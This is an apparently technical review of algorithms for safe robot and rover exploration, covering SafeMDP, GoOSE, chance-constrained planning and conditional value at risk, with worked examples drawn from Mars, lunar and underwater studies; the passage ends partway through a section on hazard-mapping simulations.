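On the Moon, a safe route can become unsafe as the Sun moves. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2023) studies a solar-powered rover that drives into areas near the south pole where the Sun never shines. The rover has to reach sunlight before its battery runs out, but a fault may delay it on the way. If faults occur on average once every 10 kilometres, a 6-kilometre drive has a 45 percent chance of at least one. After a delay of a few hours, the sunny place it was heading for may be dark when it arrives.

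Their model therefore includes the time and the battery charge as well as the rover's position. The rover can never return to an earlier time, so getting back means reaching any one of a set of acceptable states instead of its exact home state. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a simpler variant of their own definition, in which the robot must be able to return within a fixed number of steps.

VIPER, a NASA rover mission to the lunar south pole, defined a safe haven by how long a place receives sunlight while the Earth is below the horizon. Lamarre and colleagues point out that this rule excludes many regions of scientific interest, and that a rover reaching a haven with a low battery just before a period of shadow could still run out of power. They instead calculate the minimum charge the rover needs to survive at each place, depending on when it arrives. The recovery policy maximises the chance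 of reaching some place with at least that charge.

The algorithm rounds time and charge to fixed steps to keep the calculation manageable. Rounding the charge down is always cautious, but arriving later can be better or worse, depending on the shadows. The algorithm therefore tries both the earlier and the later time and uses whichever gives the higher risk. The researchers tested it only in simulation, using maps of sunlight and terrain near Cabeus Crater.

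### Safe places with no exit

A rover on a flat, sunny crater floor may satisfy every limit on tilt and battery charge and still be unable to leave. In a simulation by Turchetta and colleagues, a rover that checked the slopes but not the way back quickly got stuck.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to the safe set only if the robot can get back from it to the previous safe set, even when its moves have uncertain results. On the way back, the robot may pass through other newly approved states but must not enter any state that could harm it.

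The recovery-based shielding method instead requires that a backup policy can probably bring the robot to a set of states where it can remain safely. This rules out the crater floor only if the engineers exclude it from that set. Otherwise, the method would count a trapped rover as safe, which may be acceptable if the rover has finished its other work.

A robot may also fail to notice that it is trapped. Some software learns to recognise irreversible events by judging whether a sequence of states could also have happened in reverse. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a study of robots that learn without anyone resetting them, shows that this test fails when an object has fallen out of a robot arm's reach, because the object lies still and a sequence of identical states looks the same forwards and backwards. For the same reason, the test cannot distinguish a parked rover from a stuck one.

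### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Moldovan and Abbeel's formula averages the chance of return over the robot's beliefs. If the rover in the four-cell example believes the ramp is 80 percent likely to be firm, but only 40 percent of such ramps are, its true chance of getting home from the floor is 40 percent. The Mars simulation included uncertainty about height but not about sand, which trapped Spirit and held Opportunity for five weeks.

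The robot can check its estimates of the terrain while retreat is still easy. Before exploring Endurance crater, Opportunity drove in with all six wheels and then backed out to the rim so that the team could judge its traction from the tracks. It did the same at Victoria crater. *Opportunity's ready for a new adventure!* (Lakdawalla, 2008) describes a "toe dip" there two sols before the rover entered. The rover stayed in Victoria for 341 sols and left along its old tracks. Such a test gives direct evidence about the soil, but only for the part of the slope the rover has driven on.

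A robot can plan for the worst plausible terrain, as in the pessimistic estimate of Prajapat and colleagues. This protects it against some wrong beliefs about the terrain, but does not help if the real terrain is worse than anything the planners considered.

Even if the beliefs about the terrain are right, the return policy may work less well than expected. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested learned recovery policies on simulated robots, starting from the states in which the robots needed them. Recovery succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time on two robots but only 70 to 91 percent on a third, called Ant. Existing methods that relied on recovery kept returning Ant to unsafe states, and it fell tens of thousands of times without learning its task. The paper's new method learned the task in all ten runs with about a tenth as many falls. That is still far too many for a rover on Mars, so its engineers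 would have to measure, in simulation or on a test vehicle, how often recovery fails and account for it when estimating the chance of return.

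## How can a robot enlarge the area it treats as safe?

A robot that can get back to known ground still has to decide which new ground to trust. Driving onto a slope to see whether it holds could mean losing the robot. SafeMDP, an algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues published in 2016, takes readings on ground the robot already trusts and uses them to predict how safe the surroundings are. It adds a new place to the trusted area only if the place is safe even under a pessimistic prediction. In simulation, it explored most of the ground a rover could safely reach. Later algorithms need fewer readings or less computing time. All of these algorithms assume some limit on how abruptly safety can change from place to place, and they may never reach safe ground that lies behind a strip they can't confirm is safe.

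### Predicting safety from nearby readings

SafeMDP gives every place on a map a safety value, based for example on its slope, and sets the lowest value that counts as safe. The robot does not know these values in advance and can only measure them, with some error, at places it visits.

The robot predicts the values at unvisited places with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The model assumes that nearby places tend to have similar values. A setting called the length scale determines how quickly this similarity fades with distance.

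Suppose a robot has no information about whether the ground around it is safe. Its model initially predicts a value at the safety threshold, with a standard deviation of 4 units. The robot then takes an error-free reading of 8 units above the threshold. The pessimistic and optimistic estimates are two standard deviations below and above the prediction. If the length scale is 5 metres and similarity falls with distance along a bell curve, the model gives the following values, all measured from the threshold.

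| Distance from the reading | Pessimistic estimate | Prediction | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| 2 m | 4.3 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 3 m | 2.3 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 m | 0.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| 5 m | −1.5 | 4.9 | 11.2 |

The robot can trust the ground up to 4 metres away. At 5 metres the prediction is well above the threshold, but the pessimistic estimate is below it, so the robot doesn't go there until it has taken a reading nearer to that point. If the length scale were 2.5 metres, every distance in the table would halve, and the robot could trust the ground only up to about 2 metres away.

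### One round of SafeMDP

The robot starts in a small safe set that its operators vouch for. A single parking place is enough, as long as the robot can stay there. It then repeats five steps:

1. It updates the Gaussian process with the latest reading and calculates a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate for every place. It keeps the tightest estimates it has had so far, so a place that has passed once never drops out again.
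2. It marks every place that passes the threshold on the pessimistic estimates.
3. It drops any marked place that it could not enter in one move from the current safe set, or from which it could not return through other marked places. The rest form the new safe set.
4. It looks for "expanders", places in the safe set where a reading as high as the optimistic estimate would certify ground outside the marked area.
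5. It picks the expander with the widest gap between the two estimates, drives there by the shortest safe route and takes a reading.

The robot stops when the gap at every expander is smaller than a chosen accuracy.

The algorithm assumes that every move takes the robot exactly where it was directed, so it can check for a way back by searching for a route on a map. This is much quicker than the optimisation that Moldovan and Abbeel's method requires at every step. However, the algorithm chooses the most uncertain expander, which may be on the far side of the safe set, a drawback for a slow vehicle. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may have to travel a long way between readings.

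### How far one reading reaches

In the version of SafeMDP that Turchetta and colleagues analyse mathematically, the second step also uses a fixed rate L, the most that the safety value can change per metre. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant. A new place s passes if the safe set contains some place s′ for which

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the pessimistic estimate at s′, d is the distance between the two places and h is the threshold.

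Say the safety value changes by at most 2 units per metre, and a reading shows that the robot's position is at least 5 units above the threshold. The value cannot reach the threshold within 5/2 metres, so the reading certifies everything up to 2.5 metres away. The result depends heavily on whether the assumed rate is right:

| True maximum rate | Assumed rate | Certified distance | Lowest possible value at that distance |
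|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per metre | 2 per metre | 2.5 m | At the threshold |
| 2 per metre | 5 per metre | 1 m | 3 above |
| 5 per metre | 5 per metre | 1 m | At the threshold |
| 5 per metre | 2 per metre | 2.5 m | 7.5 below |

A robot that assumes a rate of 5 when the true rate is 2 is safe but certifies less than a sixth of the area it could have. If it assumes 2 when the true rate is 5, the ground it certifies may be dangerous from 1 metre onwards.

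The robot cannot determine the maximum rate of change from its own readings. The steepest change it has measured sets only a lower bound, since a steeper one could lie just ahead. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause note in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) that the rate is hard to estimate in practice. Their experiments, like those with SafeMDP, therefore use the Gaussian process directly to decide what is safe. This avoids choosing a rate for that step, but the length scale then plays much the same role and can also be wrong.

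### What the guarantee covers

The proof lets operators choose a probability of failure, such as 5 percent. The robot then has at least a 95 percent chance of never entering a place below the threshold during the entire exploration. After a limited number of readings, it will also have found all the ground it could certify and safely reach with readings of the chosen accuracy.

The proof requires that the robot start with a connected set of safe places, know the result of each move, and have measurement errors within a known bound. The safety value must also be smooth, and the robot must know how smooth it is and the maximum rate at which it changes.

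Accuracy is expensive. According to the formula for the number of readings, halving the permitted uncertainty requires at least four times as many.

The pessimistic estimate also has to be extremely cautious. In the proof it lies √β standard deviations below the prediction, where

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

B limits how rough the safety function can be, γ measures how much the robot could learn about it from t readings, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ at 5 percent and γ equal to 1, the first estimate would lie about 90 standard deviations below the prediction, so a robot that used this formula would hardly ever move.

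Turchetta and colleagues instead set β to 2 in their experiments, which is about 1.4 standard deviations by the same formula. If the model is right, a place that only just passes has about an 8 percent chance of being unsafe. Most places pass by a wider margin, and the simulated rover stayed safe, but this is an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

### The simulated rover beside a crater

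Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, made from orbital images and divided into 1-metre squares. The rover started on flat ground between a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. It could move in four directions and measured ground height with a typical error of 7.5 centimetres.

Within 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the area the rover could safely reach. A version that took readings at the most uncertain safe places, whether or not they were expanders, was also safe but covered only a small part of that area. Both a rover that moved at random and one that ignored the safety threshold eventually attempted an unsafe step. SafeMDP could not enter some safe ground near the crater because the model could not certify it without more readings.

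The researchers had to tune the model's settings to get both safe behaviour and useful exploration on this map. They could rerun the simulation if a setting turned out badly, which a rover on unknown ground could not do.

The simulated rover failed if it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees, and the algorithm used a stricter limit of 25. Over a 1-metre step, the two limits differ by 11 centimetres of height. The typical error in the difference between two height readings is almost as large, so the rover depends on the model combining several readings.

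These angles are benchmark settings, and no rover on Mars drives by them alone. The 30-degree figure comes from a 2007 guide to choosing Curiosity's landing site. Perseverance could not climb the sandy slopes at Midtoya, which were only around 20 degrees and would have passed the benchmark's test.

### Learning only what the task needs

SafeMDP is designed to certify all the ground it can reach, but a rover heading for an outcrop to the north gains little from certifying a plain to the south.

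*Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) added a reward, such as scientific value, that the robot also has to discover as it goes. The algorithm plans each move twice. The optimistic plan treats all uncertain ground as safe, and the pessimistic plan treats it all as unsafe. If both plans have the same predicted reward, the robot has no reason to learn more about the uncertain ground. If the optimistic plan's predicted reward is much higher, the robot heads towards the ground that accounts for the difference, but still enters only places that the pessimistic plan treats as safe.

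In 100 simulations on a simple grid, this algorithm collected 77 percent of the reward available to a robot that knew everything in advance, and explored 7.4 percent of the map. SafeMDP collected 70 percent and explored 10.6 percent. Moldovan and Abbeel's method collected 74 percent. Results varied widely from run to run, so this algorithm's 3-point lead over that method could easily be due to chance.

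In 2019, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause proposed GoOSE, an add-on that lets any ordinary planning algorithm suggest where the robot should go. If the suggested place already counts as safe, the robot goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE has the robot take readings at safe places that bear on the suggestion, until the suggested place counts as safe or can be ruled out. GoOSE also expands the safe area faster than SafeMDP. If existing readings certify a row of ten cells, SafeMDP needs nine rounds to add them one after another, while GoOSE adds them all at once.

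Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE, SafeMDP and an adapted version of the 2018 algorithm in 64 simulated journeys at 16 places on Mars. The percentages are relative to SafeMDP:

| | GoOSE | 2018 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to find a first safe path | 30% | 38% |
| Travel cost of exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per round | 38% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest readings, but the 2018 algorithm required far less travel. Reducing travel may matter more for a rover, because driving takes time and energy and the rover can take readings along the way. However, the 2018 algorithm is not guaranteed to find a path if one exists. Turchetta and colleagues point out that GoOSE could also be set to favour readings close to the robot. Both algorithms benefited in this test because the researchers first tuned the model with 1,000 readings scattered over each map. On Mars,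 such readings could come from orbit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) splits the work into two stages. The robot first enlarges its safe set, then looks for the highest reward inside it. To decide when to switch, the robot plans as if uncertain ground were safe and as rewarding as it could plausibly be, and as if ground already certified as safe were as unrewarding as it could plausibly be. If the best plan still stays on certified ground, more safety readings cannot improve the result much, and the first stage ends.

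The two researchers tried this on a grid of 40 by 30 cells taken from a map of Mars, with a slope limit of 25 degrees and a random pattern of rewards.

| Method | Share of the reward available with full knowledge |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 34% |
| Two stages, no early stopping | 49% |
| 2018 algorithm | 59% |
| Two stages, early stopping | 78% |
| Two stages, early stopping weighted by the chance that ground is safe | 81% |

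None of the methods took an unsafe action. SafeMDP's 34 percent is not very informative, because the method is not designed to collect rewards. The rise from 49 to 78 percent is more informative, because only the stopping rule changed. Much of what a robot loses to caution may therefore be time it spends certifying ground it will never use. The rule with the highest score has the same safety guarantee as the others, but no proof that its reward will be close to the best possible.

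The later simulations leave out one-way slopes. GoOSE's Mars test applied the same slope limit uphill and downhill, and Wachi and Sui defined safety for places instead of moves. In both, a rover could reverse every safe step it took, so the tests don't measure how well these methods avoid craters like the one in the SafeMDP simulation.

### A quicker estimate

A standard Gaussian process takes about eight times as long to compute when the number of readings doubles. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace it with a local average. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps a running total of nearby readings for each cell of the map. A new reading changes only the totals of the cells around it, so an update takes the same time after a thousand readings as after ten.

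The simpler estimate has an error that more readings do not remove, because a cell's average includes readings from neighbouring cells that may be safer than the cell itself. The algorithm therefore always subtracts the assumed rate of change multiplied by the radius of the neighbourhood. With the published settings, this lowers a 29-degree limit to about 25 degrees on an even slope.

Murali and colleagues simulated a rover on Martian terrain and compared CoLSAFE-MDP with Wachi and Sui's algorithm.

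| | CoLSAFE-MDP | Wachi and Sui's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| States certified as safe | 1,979 | 674 |
| Time for the exploration stage | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward stage | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

The count of 1,979 safe states is hard to accept, because the map had only 1,600 cells (40 by 40) and a sixth of them were unsafe, which leaves about 1,330. Murali and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Even a correct count would favour CoLSAFE-MDP, because the other algorithm deliberately stops enlarging its safe set once further expansion seems unlikely to be worthwhile.

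The single violation is also weak evidence. Wachi and Sui recorded no violations in their own test of the algorithm, and Murali and colleagues had to change its settings to reproduce its earlier results. Murali and colleagues also gave CoLSAFE-MDP the same assumed rate of change on Mars as on an artificial grid, so they do not seem to have derived it from the Martian terrain.

The saving in computing time is more convincing, since it follows from how the method works. Its value to a rover depends on how fast the rover's computer is. CoLSAFE-MDP needs more readings, and a reading may require driving. Perseverance takes about 39 seconds to drive a metre, so saving 10 seconds of computing over an entire exploration would not make up for driving one extra metre. On a computer a hundred times slower, the method would save more than 16 minutes.

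### Safety that changes, and moves that go wrong

SafeMDP never removes a place from its safe set. That makes sense when safety depends on the slope of bedrock, which doesn't change, but it would be a mistake for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where a sunny place can be dark a few hours later. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) adds time to the Gaussian process, so that old readings count for less than recent ones.

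If the safe area shrinks, the robot may have no safe move left. To avoid this, one algorithm plans for the worst case and tries to keep as many safe states available as possible. Its developers tested it in two simulations, one of which used real lunar terrain data.

SafeMDP also assumes that every move takes the robot exactly to its intended cell. A rover crossing a sandy slope may slide downhill. If it has a 5 percent chance of sliding one cell on each move, it has a 64 percent chance of sliding at least once in 20 moves. It can then use a row of cells only if the row below is also safe and the rover can get back from there. *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, the 2026 method that requires a way back even when moves have uncertain results, handles this case. Its safe set will usually be smaller than SafeMDP's on the same ground, because every cell the rover could slide into must also meet the method's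 requirements.

### A robot dog underground

The Oxford Robotics Institute's case study *Exploring hazardous environments with mobile robots* describes a test on a real robot. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, autonomously explored a large underground structure with narrow corridors, obstacles and poor lighting. It built a 3D map as it went and had to be able to return safely to its starting point. The radiation it had to avoid was simulated to protect the team.

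The algorithm, SafeEstMDP, learns how the hazard is distributed and weighs the estimated safety of each path against how much new map it would probably add. ORI considers it safer and faster than existing methods, and says nobody had previously demonstrated this type of exploration algorithm on a real robot. The case study gives no figures for safety or speed, but the trial shows that the algorithm can run together with real mapping and walking software, which the Mars simulations left out.

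Radiation suits this approach because it usually rises gradually. Near a small source in the open, halving the distance roughly quadruples the dose, so a robot can notice the increase and turn back. But inside a building, a thick wall can hide a source until the robot turns a corner, and the dose may then jump within a single step, with no warning from readings in the corridor.

The Oxford researchers also tested SafeEstMDP on a simulated underwater vehicle, using real data on ocean currents. The vehicle had to avoid shallow water and any current strong enough to push it there, so even deep water could be unsafe.

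### Testing soil with a leg or a scout

A robot can measure slope, radiation and water depth before they do harm. Soft sand is harder to detect in time because a crust can hide it, as one did where Spirit got stuck.

A walking robot can test the soil with each step. It can estimate how hard a foot presses from the load on its motors, and how far the foot sinks from the angles of its joints. If a push of 50 newtons sinks the foot 5 millimetres in one place and 40 in another, the second place is eight times softer. A Gaussian process could use these readings in the same way as it uses heights, with soil strength as the safety value. The robot would still have to put a foot on the soil first, but it can shift its weight gradually and pull the foot back if it sinks.

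A light walking robot could also scout ahead and send a heavier rover a map of soil strength. The rover could then start with a larger safe set, or with readings from ground it has not reached. If the scout got stuck, the mission would lose much less than if the rover did.

Engineers would need to convert the scout's readings carefully before applying them to the rover. A foot presses mainly downwards, while a driven wheel also pushes the sand backwards and can dig itself in. A crust that carries a 20-kilogram scout may also break under a one-tonne rover. To find out what reading is high enough for the rover, engineers would have to drive it over some of the ground the scout has tested and compare its slip with the scout's readings.

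### Safe ground the robot may never reach

SafeMDP guarantees complete exploration only of the ground that the robot can reach from its starting set through places certified as safe. Wachi, Sui and colleagues describe an "island" of safe states that the robot cannot reach because unsafe states surround it. If the surrounding ground really is unsafe, the robot should stay away. But if that ground is safe and the robot cannot certify it, the robot needlessly loses access to the island.

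A 10-metre passage between two safe plains might have a safety value 1 unit above the threshold all the way along. If the robot assumes that the value can change by up to 2 units per metre, a perfect reading at the entrance lets it certify only the first half metre as safe. If the cells of its map are 1 metre apart, it cannot certify the next cell, so it never enters the passage, even though the whole passage is safe.

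With cells 25 centimetres apart, the robot could advance cell by cell. But if its readings can be wrong by 1 unit, the pessimistic estimate at the entrance is exactly at the threshold, and the robot certifies nothing, whatever the cell size. Averaging four independent readings would halve the error and let the robot certify one more cell. It would then need about 160 readings to cross 10 metres. If the error came from poor calibration, it would be the same in every reading, and averaging would not reduce it.

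Wachi, Sui and colleagues leave out hazards that are either present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs, because they model safety as changing gradually. If an operator set the assumed rate of change high enough to allow for a cliff anywhere, the robot could certify almost no ground as safe. A lower rate lets the robot certify more ground, but it then needs a separate way to detect cliffs, such as a camera.

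Some learning methods can jump to a separate safe region. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) searches for the best settings of a robot arm's controller, where unsafe settings can separate one group of safe settings from another. The algorithm first explores the group around a known safe setting. As the arm moves, the algorithm records the states (positions and speeds) from which each setting works safely. It then tries a setting from outside the group. If the arm is about to move too far from every recorded state, the algorithm switches back to a setting that has worked safely from a nearby state. If the arm completes the movement without a switch, the algorithm has found a new safe setting and explores around it.

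In 20 simulated runs of 200 trials each, GoSafeOpt found the separate group and came very close to the best setting. An older method, which expands its safe set much as SafeMDP does, stayed in the first group and hardly improved. GoSafeOpt averaged 99.9 percent safety, and the older method averaged 100 percent. On a second simulated task, following a path past a wall, neither method failed, while a method that allows unsafe trials failed more than 15 times on average. Sukhija and colleagues also tested GoSafeOpt on a real robot arm.

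A rover cannot make this jump because it has to drive across the ground between two safe areas, whereas a controller can switch settings without passing through those in between. Switching to a fallback works for the arm because it can recover from the states it has recorded, but a rover may have no good fallback once a wheel has broken through a crust.

A rover has to rely on orbital or camera images for evidence about the far side of a risky stretch, because it can't get that evidence from the edge of its safe set. Orbital images can show a gentle slope beyond a steep one, and a camera can show rock beyond sand. Perseverance's planners had such evidence when they spotted rocks on Summerland Trail, but the rover had to cross loose sand to reach them. A robot that entered only certified ground would have stayed where it was. The planners went ahead because they judged the better ground worth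 the risk of crossing.

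## Should risk be capped or weighed against what is learned?

On Summerland Trail, Perseverance's planners could use their own judgement, but a robot that chooses its own path needs a rule for deciding when a risk is worth taking. It can take the most informative path whose probability of failure stays under a cap, or it can subtract a penalty for risk from the information it expects to gain on each path and take the path with the highest result. With suitable settings, the two rules often select the same path. Their results differ most when one path is slightly too risky for the cap but is expected to yield far more information than the others.

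### Three paths and two rules

Let I be the information a robot expects to gain from a path, and R the probability that it fails on the way. The rules are:

Cap: choose the path with the highest I for which R ≤ δ

Charge: choose the path with the highest I − λ × R

Here δ is the highest acceptable probability of failure, and λ is the number of units of information that the loss of the robot counts for. Engineers call the cap a chance constraint. Suppose a robot can choose between three paths:

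| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Probability of failure | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| Score with a charge of 1,000 | 5 | −4 | −42 |
| Score with a charge of 200 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Score with a charge of 30 | 9.85 | 15.4 | 16.2 |

With a 1 percent cap on risk, the robot takes path A, the only one permitted, and with a 5 percent cap it takes B. If risk carries a penalty instead, the robot takes A at a penalty of 1,000 units, B at 200 and C at 30. B yields 6 more units than A but adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, so the robot switches from A to B when the penalty falls below 6 / 0.015 = 400 units. C yields 2 more units than B and adds 4 percentage points of risk, so the switch from B to C comes at 2 / 0.04 = 50 units.

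The rules agree so often because the charge, λ, is the Lagrange multiplier of the cap, δ. To solve a problem with a cap, mathematicians maximise I − λ × (R − δ), which penalises risk above δ and rewards keeping risk below it. The term λ × δ is the same for every path, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged and reduces the formula to I − λ × R.

The path that scores highest when risk is penalized would also be the most informative path allowed under a cap set at its own level of risk. If another path offered more information at the same risk or less, it would have scored higher under the penalty.

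The reverse is not always true. Suppose another path yields 12 units at 1.5 percent risk. A 1.5 percent cap would select it, but no charge would, because it beats A only when the charge is below 200 and B only when the charge is above 800. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026) note in *When Information is Worth the Risk* that such paths can be useful compromises that a planner will never find by varying the charge.

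A planner can also choose at random between two plans, which is the idea behind *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016). If it takes B two thirds of the time and A one third, it averages 14 units, more than the 12-unit path, at an average risk of 1.5 percent. But the robot runs a 2 percent risk whenever it takes B, which operators would not accept if they meant 1.5 percent as a limit on every drive.

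### Just above and just below the cap

Now suppose a fourth path yields 100 units at 1.1 percent risk. A 1 percent cap rules it out, so the robot takes path A for 10 units. The owner gives up 90 units to avoid 0.6 percentage points of risk. A charge would have to exceed 90 / 0.006 = 15,000 units to lead to the same choice.

A cap can also lead to too much risk, because the robot ignores differences in risk among the paths the cap permits. Suppose one path yields 16.1 units at 4.9 percent risk and B yields 16 units at 2 percent. Under a 5 percent cap, the robot would choose the first path, more than doubling its risk for an extra 0.1 units. With a penalty of 200, it would choose B by a wide margin.

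### Dividing a mission's risk among its steps

An owner usually cares about losing the robot at any point in a mission, while the planner decides how close to a hazard the robot may go at each step. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives each step a share of the risk permitted for the whole mission. As in recovery-based shielding, the shares must add up to no more than the mission's limit. This keeps the mission within its limit because the chance that at least one step fails is never higher than the sum of the steps' separate chances.

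Dividing the allowed risk equally along a route is simple but wasteful. Ono and Williams compare the problem to a car race in which the driver must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but hardly any on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

Suppose an underwater vehicle must cross a seamount in 20 steps with a total risk of at most 5 percent. Currents push it off its planned depth by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the risk is divided equally, each step gets 0.25 percent and the vehicle needs a clearance of 28 metres throughout. If the summit gets 3.1 percent and the other 19 steps get 0.1 percent each, the required clearance falls to 19 metres at the summit and rises to 31 metres elsewhere. This is a good exchange if the vehicle cannot dive steeply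 enough to stay within 28 metres of the slopes anyway.

Ono and Williams' algorithm finds such exchanges by trial. It starts by giving each step an equal share of the risk and plans a path. It then takes some of the unused risk from steps where the path stays clear of the margin, divides it among the steps where the path touches the margin, and plans again. The result never gets worse from one round to the next, although it may not be the best possible.

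They tested the algorithm in simulation with a model of a real vehicle and real depth data from Monterey Bay in California. The vehicle had to stay as close to the seabed as possible for 100 seconds, with at most a 5 percent chance of hitting it.

| Method | Average height above the seabed | Share of simulated runs that failed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with equal shares | 99.3 m | Under 0.001% | 1.9 s |
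| Ono and Williams' algorithm | 55.2 m | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Planning from 20 random samples of the disturbance | 51.1 m | 8.5% | 481.2 s |

The older method used almost none of the permitted risk, so it kept the vehicle nearly twice as high as necessary. Planning from random samples brought the vehicle lowest, but it exceeded the risk cap and took almost five times as long as the stretch it was planning.

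### A Mars landing under a cap

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) extended the approach from a fixed path to a policy. The owner sets only the cap on risk, and the algorithm searches for the matching penalty for failure. It guesses a penalty, works backwards from the last step to find the best policy, and adds up that policy's risk over all the steps. It then raises the penalty if the total risk is above the cap, or lowers the penalty if the total is below, and tries again. The search usually ends after 10 to 30 rounds, with the risk at or just under the cap. Engineers can compute the policy in advance and store it as a table that even a slow flight computer can read.

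In the main test, a simulated lander had three chances to correct its course on the way down to a real 2-by-2-kilometre area of Mars. It had to avoid rocks and steep slopes while keeping the rover's later drive to a set number of scientific targets as short as possible.

| Cap on the risk of a failed landing | Charge the algorithm found | Calculated risk | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
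| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

The penalties are in metres because the algorithm weighs risk against driving distance. Under the 1 percent cap, it treats a failed landing as no worse than 725 metres of driving. It accepts almost a percentage point of extra risk to shorten the drive by 7 metres, which no mission would knowingly do. The cap was only an example for testing the algorithm, but it shows how a limit that sounds strict can imply a very low value for the rover.

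With the 0.1 percent cap, the lander used only about a sixth of the permitted risk. As the penalty for risk rises past about 800 metres, the best landing point jumps to another target with fewer obstacles around it, and the risk drops abruptly. No penalty value gives a risk close to 0.1 percent, just as none selects the 12-unit path.

Adding up the risks of each step also makes the plan slightly too cautious, because a run that would fail at two steps counts twice. In a separate path-planning test, a policy with a 10 percent risk cap failed in 8.05 percent of 10,000 simulations, and one with a 1 percent cap failed in 0.81 percent.

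NASA used a limit of this kind for the landings of Spirit and Opportunity. Before each rover entered the atmosphere, ground operators compared its probability of landing safely with a threshold to decide whether to correct its course. Ono and colleagues give the thresholds as 91 percent for Spirit and 96 percent for Opportunity.

A single cap can also cover different parts of a mission. In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram analysed a Mars rover concept with one limit on the probability of mission failure across landing and driving. A rover that can drive farther, for example, can land on safer ground farther from its targets.

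### Averaging the worst cases

A probability of failure treats all failures as equally bad and all successes as equally good. That suits a fall from a cliff but not a delay, which can last ten minutes or a week. Conditional value at risk accounts for severity by averaging the outcomes in a specified worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5 percent.

Suppose a robot makes 100 traverses, of which 95 take 10 minutes, 4 take 60 minutes and one takes 1,000 minutes. The mean is 21.9 minutes. The slowest five traverses, the worst 5 percent, average (4 × 60 + 1,000) / 5 = 248 minutes.

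This record would satisfy a rule that at most 5 percent of traverses may take longer than 10 minutes. It would still satisfy the rule if the longest traverse had taken 10,000 minutes, although the average of the worst 5 percent would then rise to 2,048 minutes.

This sensitivity to rare events also makes the measure hard to estimate. A delay that happens on average once in 100 traverses has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a given 100. If the other traverses went as before and the longest took 10 minutes, the worst 5 percent would average at most 10 minutes instead of 50, and the operators would underestimate the measure by at least a factor of five.

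Planners can cap conditional value at risk or weigh it against other goals. Robots have used this measure underground with STEP, a planner that Fan and colleagues published in 2021. *EGT* (2026) describes STEP as combining terrain uncertainty, conditional value at risk and model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short stretch, drives the first part and then plans again. A later paper on STEP covers its results in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, where robots explored unknown underground spaces and reported the objects they found. On uncertain ground, such a planner may choose a path that is certainly rough over one that is probably smooth but could hide a drop.

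*Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka, 2026) uses the measure as a penalty. Its planner simulates how a rover would follow each candidate path if the wheels gripped better or worse than expected. The planner averages the results over the worst share of these simulations and adds that average to the path's score, where lower is better. It then smooths the chosen path, again weighing risk against control effort.

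In a simulated example, a planner that ignored risk sent the rover straight between two dangerous obstacles, with a collision risk of 0.94. Smoothing the path reduced this to 0.29. When the planner included risk from the start, it chose a different route, and the risk after smoothing was 0.006. The two routes required almost the same control effort (18.4 against 18.6).

These risk figures are scores and do not measure how often the rover would collide. Kelkar and colleagues calculate them from the distance to each obstacle and treat every point along the path as a separate chance of failure, so adding more points raises the score. They also drove a small Leo rover over granular ground, where it followed its planned path with a typical error of 6 centimetres despite wheel slip. But they tracked its position with a motion-capture system, which could not be used on Mars. They report that planning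 with risk lowered the collision risk in this test too, and that the reduction across simulation and hardware was about 97 percent, but this figure is also based on calculated scores.

*TravSUITE* (2026), a navigation system for off-road driving, tolerates less risk when the vehicle is moving fast and more when it is making little progress. Accepting more risk could free a robot hesitating in front of harmless grass, but it could also be dangerous on sand, where slow progress may mean the wheels are already digging in.

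### When failure ends the observations

Srivastava and colleagues compared capping risk with weighing it against what is learned, using a simulation where a robot has to map hidden hazards. The robot explores a 15-by-15 grid and can observe only the cells it enters. Its sensor detects 90 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of safe cells. In the main set of runs, 10 percent of the cells contain a hazard, which destroys the robot 70 percent of the time.

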